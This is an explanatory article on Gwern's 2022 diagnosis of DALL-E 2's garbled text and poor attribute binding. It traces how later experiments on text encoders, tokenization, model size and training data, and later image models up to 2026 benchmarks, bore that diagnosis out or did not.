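# Gwern's 2022 explanation of DALL-E 2's garbled text and muddled scenes, and how the prediction turned out

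## DALL-E 2's errors and Gwern's 2022 explanation

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced on 6 April 2022, is a text-to-image model. A user types a description, called a prompt or caption, and the model generates a matching picture. Its pictures were crisper and more convincing than most people had seen from such systems, but early users ran into two kinds of mistake.

DALL-E 2 made errors in text rendering, which means drawing legible, correctly spelled words. For the prompt "A sign that says deep learning", it drew signs with garbled lettering. It also made errors in compositionality, which means making the objects in a picture, their properties and their relations match the prompt. For "a red cube on top of a blue cube", it tended to muddle the two colours. This prompt tests a part of compositionality called attribute binding, or attaching each property to the right object.

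Swimmer963, a user of the forum LessWrong with early access to the model, described both faults that spring in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, after probably dozens of hours of use. DALL-E 2 could reliably spell "STOP", but only on a stop sign. It could draw Captain America and Iron Man separately, but it blended them when drawing them together, as if it had pooled their traits and assigned them mostly at random.

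Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for arguing that neural networks keep improving as they grow, replied in a long comment under that post. Gwern blamed particular engineering choices at OpenAI for the faults and predicted that techniques already in use elsewhere would remove them.

### From caption to picture

OpenAI called DALL-E 2's method unCLIP. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 13 April 2022) describes the method, which builds on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model with two halves. One half turns a caption into a fixed-length list of numbers, the text vector, and the other turns a picture into an image vector of the same length. The training is called contrastive because it pushes the two vectors of a matching pair close together and those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP learns only to match captions with pictures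 and does not generate images.

Generation then runs in four steps:

1. CLIP's text half turns the caption into a text vector.
2. A network called the prior takes the caption and the text vector and generates an image vector, of the sort CLIP might have produced from a real picture with that caption. Many pictures fit any one caption, so there is no single right answer. In the version that worked best, the prior generates two candidates and keeps the one closer to the text vector.
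3. A decoder turns the image vector into a small picture, 64 pixels by 64. The decoder is a modified version of GLIDE, OpenAI's text-to-image model of 2021. GLIDE is a diffusion model, meaning that it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step.
4. Two further diffusion models enlarge the picture to 256 by 256 and then to 1024 by 1024 pixels. Neither receives the caption.

Write *x* for the picture, *y* for the caption and *z* for the image vector. The whole system is then

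P(*x* | *y*) = P(*x* | *z*, *y*) · P(*z* | *y*)

where the prior supplies the second factor and the decoder the first. The equation is exact, because CLIP computes *z* from *x* with no randomness. The caption *y* appears in the decoder's factor too, so in principle the decoder can still recover anything in the caption that the vector leaves out.

This indirect method produced more varied images. When Ramesh and colleagues had people compare unCLIP with GLIDE, they preferred unCLIP for diversity 70.5% of the time, for realism 48.9% of the time, and for matching the caption 45.3% of the time, each with a margin of error of about three points. So the new method was a little less accurate on ordinary captions. The paper reports that unCLIP also struggled more than GLIDE on the harder cube prompt.

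### Tokens in place of letters

A program called a tokenizer cuts the caption into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words, and replaces each token with a number, so these networks don't receive the caption as letters. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, or BPE, which builds its vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that often occur together.

In *bpe blues*, the blogger nostalgebraist described the oddities of one such tokenizer, that of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. It converts a line break followed by "Example text" into three numbers: 198 for the line break, 16281 for "Example" and 2420 for "text" with the space before it. If "Example" follows a space instead of a line break, it becomes 17934. Nothing in the numbers 16281 and 17934 shows that they stand for the same seven letters, or that either contains an *x*. The tokenizer can also split words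 in unexpected places. In the middle of a sentence, "farther" is the single token 18485, but when capitalised at the start of a sentence it becomes "F", "art" and "her".

A language model can do quite well without information about how its tokens are spelled, but an image model needs it to paint a word on a shop front, because it has to produce the letters side by side. It must have learned from pictures what each token looks like written out. Ramesh and colleagues made this point, and it fits the stop sign, since few words appear in photographs so often, always in the same four letters.

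### What Gwern claimed

Gwern wrote the comment in spring 2022, between OpenAI's paper in April and Google's announcement of its rival model Imagen in late May. Gwern was replying to a reader who had asked how many of DALL-E 2's failings would go away with more computing power and training data. The comment is also on gwern.net under the title *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*.

Gwern's general answer was that hardly any field of machine learning had run out of gains from scale, meaning the computation, data and parameters that go into a model, and that a tenfold increase in computing budgets would not be wasted. Gwern added that the only known scaling curve for diffusion models was an old one that bent a little, and attributed the bend to poorly chosen training settings. Gwern then went through the failings one at a time, with much more confidence about some than others.

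Gwern is fairly tentative about the cause of the garbled text ("this is an odd one") but firm that drawing words is not intrinsically hard. OpenAI's demonstrations of the first DALL-E, in 2021, had shown imperfect but readable words on teapots and storefronts. Nostalgebraist had got excellent text from a small specialised model, and other people were getting good text from models much smaller than DALL-E 2. If weaker systems could draw readable text, the trouble had to lie in something peculiar to DALL-E 2. This is a good argument against any fundamental barrier to drawing text, though it rests on demonstrations and impressions rather than counts of correctly spelled words.

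Gwern offered three candidates for the peculiarity. The first was unCLIP, though Gwern admitted, "I don't really get the unCLIP approach". The second was BPE. Both came from OpenAI's own paper, which had suggested that the CLIP vector might not record spelling precisely and that BPE probably made matters worse. Gwern had long complained about BPE and welcomed the passage. The third candidate was Gwern's own suggestion that the commercial picture collections OpenAI had licensed might contain far fewer images with writing in them than the open internet does.

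BPE cannot be the reason DALL-E 2 was worse than its predecessor, because the first DALL-E used it too. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), OpenAI's paper on that model, describes a network that took up to 256 BPE tokens of caption followed by 1,024 tokens of image, so it had no access to letters either. BPE might still make spelling harder for both models, which is all that OpenAI's researchers had claimed.

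The evidence that CLIP's vector loses the spelling is also mixed. Ramesh and colleagues tested a photograph of an apple with a label reading "iPod". CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 99.98% confidence, so written words do affect its output. Yet when the decoder redrew the picture from the CLIP vector, it produced apples and never iPods. CLIP seems to register which word is present. The vector may still not hold the order of the letters in a form the decoder could use, but the paper raises this only as a possibility.

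Gwern proposed testing whether unCLIP or the training data was to blame by giving the same prompts to raw GLIDE, without unCLIP. GLIDE should do text much better if unCLIP is the cause, and about as badly if the training data are. Outsiders had no good way to run this test, since OpenAI had released only a small and heavily filtered version of GLIDE. OpenAI's researchers could have run it. Their paper compares the two models on the cube prompt, but it shows only unCLIP samples for the sign that says "deep learning". The test also could not distinguish poor data from BPE, because GLIDE works from tokens too, so either could explain bad text from GLIDE.

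Low resolution, which is not on the comment's list, may also have contributed. Ramesh and colleagues blamed the 64-by-64-pixel starting size for the lack of detail in busy scenes such as Times Square, and expected a larger starting size to help, though it would require more compute. Lettering on a distant sign gets only a handful of pixels at that size, so it probably suffers too.

Gwern was much surer about the muddled scenes, writing that "this one is easy". The individual objects in DALL-E 2's pictures generally looked fine, but they were in the wrong arrangement or had each other's properties. This suggested that the fault lay in the part of the system that interprets the caption rather than the parts that paint the image. Gwern wrote that CLIP had given GLIDE "the wrong blueprint and that is irreversible".

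Two arguments support this. The first, which Gwern credits to nostalgebraist, is that a CLIP vector has the same length whether the caption has three words or sixty, so a long description with many nested details has to fit into the same space as a short one. The second is that contrastive training does little to make CLIP represent relations. Suppose a training batch contains a picture of a red box on top of a blue box, along with pictures of a dog, a beach and a wedding. CLIP can pick out the right caption from the words "red", "blue" and "box" alone. Ignoring which box is on top would only cause mistakes if the same batch also held a picture with the boxes the other way round, captioned accordingly, and such pairs are rare in pictures gathered from the web.

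OpenAI's paper has some direct evidence for this. Ramesh and colleagues had the decoder redraw scenes from their CLIP image vectors. In two of the three examples they printed, the colours of two objects got mixed up, and in the third the model did not reliably reproduce the objects' relative sizes. The prior plays no part here because the vector comes straight from a picture, so the errors must arise in CLIP's vector or in how the decoder uses it. Three pictures and one cube prompt are limited evidence, and Gwern made the same point about the cubes, noting that the paper contained no extensive or quantitative evaluation.

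### Remedies, and no date for them

Gwern suggested fixes for each suspected cause. If the data lacked text, OpenAI could find text-heavy collections or make them by pasting random words in random fonts onto random images. If unCLIP was the problem, OpenAI could let users bypass it and work with GLIDE directly, perhaps starting a complicated scene in GLIDE and refining it in the full system. In the longer term, someone might design a better unCLIP or improve the basic image models enough to produce varied pictures without it.

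For the longer term, Gwern put most weight on a better text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers the image generator can use. CLIP's was tiny, about 0.06 billion parameters in the base version, and had learned language from scratch from short image captions. Gwern expected a proper language model such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, more than a thousand times larger, to do much better once joined to an image model. DeepMind had already combined the two kinds of model in Flamingo, though Flamingo answers questions about pictures and does not draw them. Gwern therefore saw no need for a new architecture, which was partly a reply to people who took DALL-E 2's mistakes as a sign that such systems lack causal understanding. Gwern thought their complaint was really about CLIP, which is "a very bad way to understand language".

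Gwern concluded that the problems "all look soluble to me by pursuing just known techniques", but did not forecast when. Gwern also allowed that garbled text might be easy to fix, or might have an obvious fix that nobody would implement for a long time. This makes the prediction hard to disprove in the short run. The prediction also covers two different changes, making the same system ten times bigger and replacing CLIP with a language model, which might itself be bigger. If only the replacement worked, the comment would still be right that known techniques suffice, but "simple-minded scaling" would deserve less of the credit.

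Swimmer963 had already made part of this prediction, guessing in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* that scaling the model up would eventually let it "crack spelling". The two disagreed about scenes. Swimmer963 thought the trouble with two characters looked like something close to a conceptual limitation, while Gwern thought a bad component caused it.

### The caption's second route

The decoder also received information about the caption outside the CLIP vector, contrary to what the blueprint metaphor suggests, as nostalgebraist, whose analysis Gwern was drawing on, had already pointed out. GLIDE has its own text encoder, which gives the image generator a sequence of vectors that grows with the length of the caption. Ramesh and colleagues kept this encoder and added the CLIP vector alongside it, as four extra tokens at the end of the sequence and a further signal elsewhere in the network.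 They hoped the text encoder would capture what CLIP missed, such as which properties belong to which objects, but found that it "offers little help in this regard".

So the decoder had the information but failed to use it, which puzzled Nostalgebraist. Older language networks had been limited by compressing a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector, and researchers got much better results when they gave the network access to each word through a mechanism called attention. By that precedent, GLIDE's route should have helped a lot. Nostalgebraist guessed, with low confidence, that parts of the input compete for attention, and that the four CLIP tokens were so rich in information that they crowded out the words of the caption.

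The training procedure makes something like this plausible. During the decoder's training, OpenAI's researchers blanked out the caption half of the time and the CLIP vector only 10% of the time (5% according to another passage of the paper). The decoder therefore nearly always had the vector to go on, and often had nothing else. When the researchers gave the finished decoder only the caption, its pictures were clearly the worst of the three set-ups they compared. GLIDE, which learned from captions all along, handled the cubes better than unCLIP.

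Gwern's diagnosis therefore holds up reasonably well, though the mechanism is different. "Irreversible" is too strong, since a decoder with the full caption could in principle have corrected a bad blueprint. But adding unCLIP to GLIDE does seem to have made binding worse. Nostalgebraist found another example in the paper's own illustrations. Given a prompt for a green vase of red roses, GLIDE made the vase green and unCLIP did not. A fix that gives the image generator a more detailed version of the caption will do little if the generator can get through training without using it.

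The prior is less likely to have been at fault. In a small-scale test, Ramesh and colleagues trained a decoder directly on CLIP's text vectors, skipping the prior, and compared it with a small unCLIP system. Human judges preferred unCLIP on caption match 53.1% of the time (±3.1 points), which is close to a tie. Both systems depended on CLIP, so if CLIP's vectors lack the relations between objects, using or skipping the prior could not have helped much.

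### Gwern's follow-ups

In another LessWrong discussion, a reader was struck that text in dreams is jumbled too. Gwern replied that bad text was probably "some relatively uninteresting aspect of DALL-E 2", and gave the example of StyleGAN, an Nvidia image generator whose captions had looked like Cyrillic or an invented alphabet. The cause was a setting that mirrored training pictures at random, a common way to enlarge a dataset, rather than anything profound about how such networks learn. Nvidia had switched it on, so the network had been trained on writing both forwards and backwards. A later model, trained on anime with the setting off, produced text that looked like Japanese.

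Removing the flip fixed the shapes of the characters in the anime model's text, so a strange symptom had a mundane cause. The case is weaker evidence about spelling, because Japanese readers confirmed that the text was still complete nonsense.

Then Google announced Imagen, which used a much larger text encoder instead of CLIP. Gwern, who had only skimmed the material, wrote under *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* that Imagen looked convincingly better than DALL-E 2 and rendered words correctly in its samples. Gwern took this as "strong support (already)" for the claims that the problems with text and complex scenes were not deep and that fixing them required little more than scaling the components "almost as-is". Gwern later added that Parti, a second Google model that generated images piece by piece as the first DALL-E had, also did well on these problems.

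The quick success supports Gwern's prediction that known techniques would be enough, but it is much weaker evidence for his diagnosis of the errors. Imagen dropped the CLIP vector and used a far larger language model at the same time, so its better pictures could have come from either change, and its encoder still received tokens instead of letters. Separating these causes requires experiments that vary one while holding the others fixed.

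## Experiments on text encoders, tokenization and model size

Google researchers published the most informative experiments in three papers in 2022. Two introduced the image models Imagen and Parti, and the third investigated why image models misspell words. The researchers did not set out to test Gwern's comment, but their experiments cover most of the causes Gwern suspected.

### A language model in place of CLIP

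Saharia, Chan and colleagues built Imagen around T5, a Google language model trained only on text, instead of CLIP (*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, 2022). They left T5's encoder unchanged while they trained the rest of the system. The encoder turns the caption into a sequence of vectors, one for each token, and the image generator uses the whole sequence. Like DALL-E 2, Imagen uses two more diffusion models to enlarge a small initial image, but in Imagen these models also receive the caption.

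To find out how much the encoder mattered, Saharia and colleagues trained several image generators of 300 million parameters, each with a different encoder. They tried five sizes of T5, two sizes of an older language model called BERT, and the text half of CLIP. They tested the generators on captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and scored the results in two ways. CLIP measured how well each picture matched its caption, and FID measured the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. Larger T5 encoders generally did better on both. Enlarging the image generator from 300 million to 2 billion parameters also helped, but less.

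This supports Gwern, who had put most weight on a better text encoder, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. The largest T5 is over forty times the size of the second smallest, while the largest image generator was less than seven times the size of the smallest, so some of the encoder's advantage may come from the wider range of sizes. A large frozen encoder also takes little compute to use, since researchers can compute its vectors once and store them.

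On COCO, the largest T5 encoder (T5-XXL, 4.6 billion parameters) did no better than CLIP, but it did better on harder prompts. Saharia and colleagues wrote a set of 200, called DrawBench, in 11 categories that include colours, positions, counting and quoted text. Raters compared eight pictures from each of two models and chose the set they preferred or said they had no preference. The small image generators did badly on DrawBench, so the researchers trained two larger ones, of a billion parameters each, one with T5-XXL and one with CLIP. Raters preferred the T5-XXL pictures considerably more often, and in all 11 categories when judging how well the pictures matched the caption.

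So Gwern seems to have been right that CLIP is poor at understanding complicated captions, but the reason is less clear. T5-XXL was far larger than CLIP's text encoder, so its advantage could come from its size, from training on ordinary text instead of by contrastive matching, or from both. The experiment also did not test unCLIP itself. Saharia and colleagues used the output of CLIP's second-to-last layer, which still has a separate vector for each token, whereas DALL-E 2 relied on a single vector for the whole picture.

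They did test compression separately, using T5. Two versions of the model combined the token vectors into one, either by plain averaging or by a learned weighting. Both did noticeably worse than the version in which the image generator could attend to every token. This supports nostalgebraist's argument about fitting a long caption into one fixed-length vector.

### GLIDE without unCLIP

An appendix to the Imagen paper reports something close to the raw-GLIDE test that Gwern proposed. Raters compared Imagen with GLIDE and with DALL-E 2 on DrawBench, using GLIDE samples that OpenAI's researchers supplied and DALL-E 2 samples that they allowed to be used. When judging how well the images matched the captions, raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 in 7 of the 11 categories and to GLIDE in 8.

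Saharia and colleagues found GLIDE considerably better than DALL-E 2 at matching colours to objects in prompts such as "a yellow book and a red vase". This agrees with OpenAI's earlier results for cubes and strengthens the case that unCLIP made attribute binding worse.

On prompts with quoted text, by contrast, raters found Imagen much better than both DALL-E 2 and GLIDE. GLIDE doesn't use unCLIP, so its trouble with text suggests a cause that the two OpenAI models shared, such as tokenized captions, a small text encoder or the training data. But the raters never compared GLIDE with DALL-E 2 directly. GLIDE could have been somewhat better at text than DALL-E 2 and still have lost clearly to Imagen, in which case unCLIP would be partly responsible for DALL-E 2's errors.

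### The same design at four sizes

Parti is the closest thing to a test of plain scaling. Yu, Xu and colleagues trained it at 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, 2022). Parti is autoregressive. It generates a picture as 1,024 image tokens, predicting each from the caption and the tokens before it. The researchers trained all four models on the same mixture of data and used the same method to turn pictures into tokens. Each model made 16 pictures per prompt, and a separate model picked the one that best fitted the caption.

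FID fell with each increase in model size, from 14.10 to 10.71, 8.10 and 7.23. Yu and colleagues had people compare the two largest models on more than 1,600 prompts, with five raters for each pair of pictures. Most raters favoured the 20-billion-parameter model for matching the caption on 62.7% of prompts, and for realism on 56.8%.

Google Research's web page about Parti gives higher figures for the comparison of the two largest models, 75.9% for caption match and 63.2% for realism. The paper reports those same numbers for a comparison between the 20-billion-parameter model and a baseline that retrieved the closest existing picture from the training data. The paper's lower figures are therefore the ones to use for the effect of size.

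As Gwern would have hoped, the 20-billion-parameter model's advantage over the 3-billion-parameter model in caption match was especially large on prompts that called for writing or symbols, unusual perspectives or imaginary scenes. On the simplest prompts, the larger model's pictures were no more realistic than the smaller one's, and perhaps slightly less so. In the examples that Yu and colleagues printed, accurate writing appeared at 20 billion parameters, including "Welcome Friends!" on a sign held by a kangaroo and "Very Deep Learning" on a green sign at the Grand Canyon. The smaller model's lettering was less precise.

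Parti managed this without access to letters, since its captions arrived as tokens from a vocabulary of 16,000. None of its training data had been specially collected or made to teach it to write. Still, Yu and colleagues called its text rendering "often hit-or-miss". The model commonly got a few characters wrong on simple prompts, and more on complicated ones. Yu and colleagues didn't count correctly spelled words at each model size, so the paper shows that spelling clearly improved with size, but not by how much.

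Two of Parti's results fit Gwern's account less well. In the first, Yu and colleagues trained the text encoder on ordinary text and on captioned images before joining it to the rest of the system, and at 3 billion parameters they found no significant improvement in the pictures on average. The encoder also lost much of its general language ability during the image training, and its score on a test of recognizing grammatical sentences fell from 55.2 to 20.4. Imagen's encoder was frozen, which prevented any such loss and may be why Imagen gained more from a pretrained language model. If so, an image generator has to be trained in a way that preserves what its language model knows in order to get the full benefit of it.

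Parti also muddled scenes, although it has no CLIP vector in its pipeline. Even at 20 billion parameters, it let colours spread from one object to another and mixed up the features of two animals in the same picture. It usually placed objects at random when the prompt specified left or right. Given a prompt for three stacked red cubes with a blue sphere on one side and two green cones on the other, it made mistakes in both colour and position. Yu and colleagues picked these pictures to illustrate failures, so the pictures don't show how often Parti made such mistakes. Still, unCLIP can't have been the only reason that image models of 2022 muddled their scenes, even if it made DALL-E 2 worse than GLIDE.

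### Learning to spell from tokens

Imagen and Parti both received tokens, so neither tests the effect of tokenization. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) tested it directly in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*. They call a text encoder character-blind if it receives only tokens, and character-aware if it also receives individual letters or bytes (the small units in which computers store text).

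Liu and colleagues first tested language models without images. Their test, WikiSpell, gives a model a word from the online dictionary Wiktionary and asks for the same word with a space between each letter. This is trivial for a program that has the letters, but a character-blind model must have learned the spelling of each token during training. They grouped the words by how often they occur on the web and tested 1,000 from each group.

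The table gives the percentage of English words each model spelled exactly right. T5 and PaLM, a much larger Google language model, are character-blind. ByT5 is a relative of T5 that takes bytes as input.

| Word frequency | T5-Base (0.25 billion parameters) | T5-XXL (11 billion) | ByT5-Base (0.3 billion) | PaLM (8 billion) | PaLM (62 billion) | PaLM (540 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common 1% | 14 | 66 | 97 | 84 | 99 | 100 |
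| 1–10% | 29 | 69 | 97 | 62 | 98 | 99 |
| 10–20% | 35 | 73 | 96 | 70 | 97 | 99 |
| 20–30% | 32 | 68 | 96 | 71 | 97 | 99 |
| Rarest 50% | 29 | 65 | 97 | 69 | 97 | 99 |

T5-Base did worst at spelling the most common words, 87% of which are single tokens for T5. Rarer words are split into pieces, and a model can learn the spelling of a piece from other words that contain it. When Liu and colleagues trained all of T5-XXL on the spelling task, instead of keeping the encoder frozen, its accuracy on the rarest words rose from 65% to 90%. Its accuracy on the most common words rose only from 66% to 68%, because practice on other words provides no information about a token that appears in none of them.

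Liu and colleagues call PaLM's near-perfect scores the "spelling miracle". They don't know how PaLM learned to spell, but suggest that it could have learned from web pages containing pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists, typing errors and words spelled out with dashes. They say the miracle requires more than 100 billion parameters, which seems too strict for English, since PaLM already scored 97% to 99% at 62 billion. The threshold fits other languages better, since the average over seven languages including English was 79% for the 62-billion model and 92% for the 540-billion model, with only 63% on Thai. Byte-reading models averaged 98% or 99% at every size.

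Accuracy rises with size within each family, from T5-Base to T5-XXL and from the smallest PaLM to the largest. But the columns don't form a single scaling curve, because T5 and PaLM differ in design and training data. Liu and colleagues also trained T5 and ByT5 on thousands of spelling examples, with the encoders frozen, but gave PaLM only 20 examples in its prompt.

### Giving an image model the letters

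Liu and colleagues then trained five image generators with a shortened version of the Imagen recipe. Two used T5 encoders, two used ByT5 encoders, and one combined T5-XXL with a small ByT5 that added less than 5% to the encoder's size. They trained all five for the same number of steps on the same public collection of captioned web images.

In the main test, DrawText Spelling, the models had to draw a sign with a given word on it. The test used 500 words, 100 from each of five frequency groups, with four pictures per word. Text-recognition software checked the pictures, and partly correct words got no credit.

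The character-aware models beat the T5 models by more than 25 percentage points on the most common words and more than 30 on the rarest. Size doesn't explain this, because the smaller ByT5 encoder did better than T5-XXL despite being 43% smaller. The character-aware models also beat a version of Imagen that the researchers had trained further on uncropped pictures. The margin was more than 15 points on common words and more than 30 on rare ones, although Imagen had trained over six times as long. The paper reports an overall improvement from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones, apparently measured from this version of Imagen.

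The true gap may be even bigger, because the software marked some correct pictures as wrong, and did so more often for ByT5. When Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 34% of the larger ByT5 model's supposed errors were correct, compared with 9% of T5-XXL's.

On a set of irregular verbs, the T5 models added a false "-ed" ending in 11% of pictures, such as "fighted" for "fought". They also spelled some words phonetically, such as "accomidate". The character-aware models never made either kind of error. A character-blind encoder seems to pass on a word's meaning and rough sound but not its spelling, so the image generator has to infer the letters. Generating more pictures doesn't help when that information is missing. In 100 pictures of the word "exquisite", the T5-XXL model never spelled it correctly.

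Every model also made other errors, such as dropping, repeating and merging letters. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to the image generator, which has trouble shaping and placing letters even when it has the right spelling. All the models struggled with longer phrases.

Low resolution seems to matter less than expected. These generators worked at 64 by 64 pixels, the same starting size as DALL-E 2's, and the best of them still spelled 94% of common words correctly. But the test put a single word on a prominent sign, so it is weak evidence about small lettering in a busy street. Cropping may also have hurt spelling. Developers often trim training pictures to a square, which can cut words in half, and Imagen's spelling improved after extra training on uncropped images.

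Models that replaced tokens entirely with bytes followed captions less well overall. On DrawBench, raters judged that the T5-XXL model matched the caption better than the pure ByT5 models did on about 60% of prompts. The ByT5 models were particularly bad with colours, and might draw a yellow banana when the prompt called for a red one. Factors other than byte input may explain this. ByT5 was trained on about a hundred languages and on roughly 70 times less English than T5, and the researchers hadn't tuned the setting that controls how strictly the generator follows the caption. The model that combined T5 with a small ByT5 kept most of the spelling gains without a significant loss on other prompts.

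ByT5 was also trained in many languages, so the encoders differ in more than their input. Liu and colleagues argue that this should have made ByT5 worse at English words, so its success most likely comes from its access to letters. They tested only frozen encoders, and the gain might be larger or smaller in a model like Parti, which trains its encoder along with everything else.

### Tokenization and scale

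Gwern suspected that tokenization caused the bad spelling, but also expected scaling to fix it. These views are in some tension, because if tokens hide the letters, a bigger model still receives the same uninformative input. Tokenization can't be much of a barrier if scaling is enough to overcome it.

The experiments suggest that language models can learn to spell from tokens, but must be much larger to do so than models that read bytes. With bytes as input, a model of 0.3 billion parameters could spell nearly any English word. PaLM, which doesn't see individual characters, was still unreliable at 8 billion parameters and nearly perfect at 62 billion, about 200 times the size of the byte model. Imagen's text encoder had only 4.6 billion parameters, and DALL-E 2's was smaller still.

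The tokenization diagnosis holds up well for wrong letters, since Liu and colleagues removed many of these errors at a fixed size or even with a smaller encoder. It doesn't account for merged letters or jumbled phrases. The case for scale is also good, at least in English, but the evidence is incomplete. PaLM could spell, but these experiments never connected it to an image generator. Parti, which does generate images, rendered text better as its size increased, but its largest version still made mistakes. In 2022, a developer who wanted correct spelling would have done better to add a small byte encoder than to wait for a text encoder ten times larger.

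Developers later had some success at rendering text without character-level encoders. *TextGuider* (2025), a paper on improving the text in generated images, contrasts methods that use such encoders with newer diffusion models that process caption and picture together. It calls the newer models' text promising even without additional training, and credits their strong text encoders and attention mechanisms. This fits Gwern's expectations, but it is a judgement from a survey of earlier work, not an experiment that separates the effect of the encoders from that of the attention mechanisms.

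### More writing in the training data

The last cause Gwern suspected was a shortage of training images containing text. In a random sample of 100 of the web images that Liu and colleagues used, about 71 contained text, and in many cases it corresponded to the caption. Their T5 models still misspelled common words, so having many images with text is not enough for a character-blind model of that size to spell reliably. But the researchers didn't vary the amount of text, and DALL-E 2's data may have contained much less.

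Developers have since adopted Gwern's suggestion of pasting words onto training pictures. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes three kinds of artificial example: text alone, text placed in realistic scenes, and complex layouts with several lines or fonts. These are needed, according to the report, because writing is scarce and unevenly distributed in natural images. Another model captions the text-in-scene pictures, describing how the words relate to their surroundings, and strict filters remove examples with illegible text.

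*TextSculptor* (2026) provides a more controlled test, on a model that edits the writing in existing pictures. When the researchers left out the training examples in which the model had to generate a picture containing given words, its text accuracy fell to 0.56 and its visual quality score fell from 0.68 to 0.61. In a separate test, they kept those examples but pasted only one piece of text, instead of several, onto each picture used for editing, and visual quality fell to 0.60. Text-rich data therefore helps even when the model stays the same. But editing a sign is easier than inventing one, and leaving out examples may also have reduced the total amount of training data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a model like DALL-E 2.

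## Written text in image models since 2022

The 2022 experiments changed one component at a time, but in research models that the public mostly couldn't use. In the products that companies released afterwards, short English text didn't become fairly reliable until 2025. Whole pages of text followed in 2026, at least in the best models.

### DALL-E 3 and Gwern's 2023 note

OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in autumn 2023. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes part of its training. Web captions often leave out the writing that appears in a picture, so the researchers trained a captioning model to write long descriptions that included any prominent words, and used its output for 95% of DALL-E 3's training captions. This refines Gwern's suspicion about the training data. A model learns little about spelling from a photograph of a shop front if the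 caption leaves out the shop's name.

Betker and colleagues credited the new captions with DALL-E 3's ability to write, but they called that ability "unreliable" because words came out with missing or extra characters. They suspected that the text encoder, a T5 model like Imagen's, caused these errors because it receives tokens instead of letters. They hoped to try character-level language models next. They didn't publish how often DALL-E 3 spelled words correctly. Raters preferred it to two competitors on a set of 170 prompts, some of which asked for text, but the paper doesn't score those prompts separately.

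In late 2023 Gwern added a note to *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, citing Imagen, Parti, DALL-E 3 and the "spelling miracle" paper by Liu and colleagues. Gwern wrote that it was now "fairly consensus" in deep learning that text in images is simply a matter of scale and that tokenization damages it.

DALL-E 3 is reasonable evidence for the claim about tokenization, since OpenAI's own researchers also suspected tokenization. It is poor evidence for the claim about scale because, although it was bigger than the models in the paper's caption experiments, it also had a new decoder that markedly improved fine details such as lettering. OpenAI's researchers also proposed fixing the remaining errors by supplying letters rather than by making the model bigger. Gwern's note is about what researchers believed, but it cites no survey of them. As a description of what released models could do, it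 would have been premature, because the best-known image model of the day still misspelled words.

### From GPT-4o to ChatGPT Images 2.0

In March 2025, OpenAI gave image generation to GPT-4o, then the language model behind ChatGPT. The new generator is autoregressive and "natively embedded within ChatGPT", whereas DALL-E is a diffusion model, according to an addendum to GPT-4o's safety documentation (OpenAI, 2025). The launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (OpenAI, 2025), includes a prompt for a photograph of a whiteboard with more than 50 handwritten words, far more text than on a stop sign. However, the resulting picture is captioned "Best of 8", which indicates that OpenAI chose it from eight attempts.

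Futurism reported that the model invented characters when writing in languages such as Korean. The Express Tribune listed other limits that OpenAI had acknowledged, including trouble with very dense pictures such as a full periodic table.

Google released Nano Banana Pro on 20 November 2025. Google product managers Fortin and Raisinghani wrote in *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model* that Google had built it on its language model Gemini 3 Pro. Willison (2025), a software developer with early access, quoted documentation in which Google promised legible text for infographics, menus and diagrams without giving an accuracy figure.

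OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists dense text among the main improvements. A new "thinking" mode lets the system search the web and reason about a prompt before it finishes the picture. Willison (2026) showed a chaotic animal scene to which the model had added an unrequested road sign with the correctly spelled text "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS".

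Both companies have since released updates. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (8 September 2026) focuses on editing and speed and gives no figure for text accuracy. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google began moving its Google Pics app to Nano Banana 2.1 on 16 November, with cleaner text among the advertised improvements.

### How benchmarks score the text

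Most tests of text rendering use software to read the writing in a generated picture and compare it with the words in the prompt. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes one widely used test, CVTG-2K, whose 2,000 prompts each ask for two to five separate pieces of English text. Word accuracy is the share of the requested words that the software reads back correctly.

CVTG-2K also has a more lenient measure based on edit distance, the number of characters that have to be added, deleted or changed to turn one string into another. The usual score is 1 − *d*/*L*, where *d* is the edit distance between the requested and drawn text and *L* is the length of the longer one. A sign that reads "deep lerning" instead of "deep learning" gets 50% for word accuracy but about 92% (1 − 1/13) by edit distance.

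*X-Omni* (2025) introduced LongText-Bench, which has 160 prompts in eight categories. A model that can read images transcribes the text in each picture, and the score is the accuracy of the transcribed text. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) points out that, despite its name, the benchmark mostly measures accuracy on strings of under 100 characters.

The most demanding of these tests is *UltraText Bench* (2026). It has 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, for things like receipts, newspapers, dashboards and comic panels. Each prompt gives the exact wording for 4 to 12 regions of the picture. The hardest English prompts average 2,387 characters, or roughly 400 words. An AI judge compares the picture with a full list of what should be where, and gives six ratings from 0 to 100. The ratings combine into

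Composite = 0.60 × fidelity + 0.30 × clarity + 0.05 × spatial quality + 0.05 × scene quality

where fidelity is the average of the ratings for accuracy and completeness. These are a judge's impressions and not percentages of correct characters. In one example, a menu got 10 for accuracy and 100 for completeness, so its fidelity was 55 even though the judge thought most of the wording was wrong.

The table gives LongText-Bench scores as percentages for English and Chinese, and UltraText Bench scores as composite ratings. OpenAI offers the GPT-4o generator and ChatGPT Images 2.0 to developers as GPT Image 1 and GPT Image 2.

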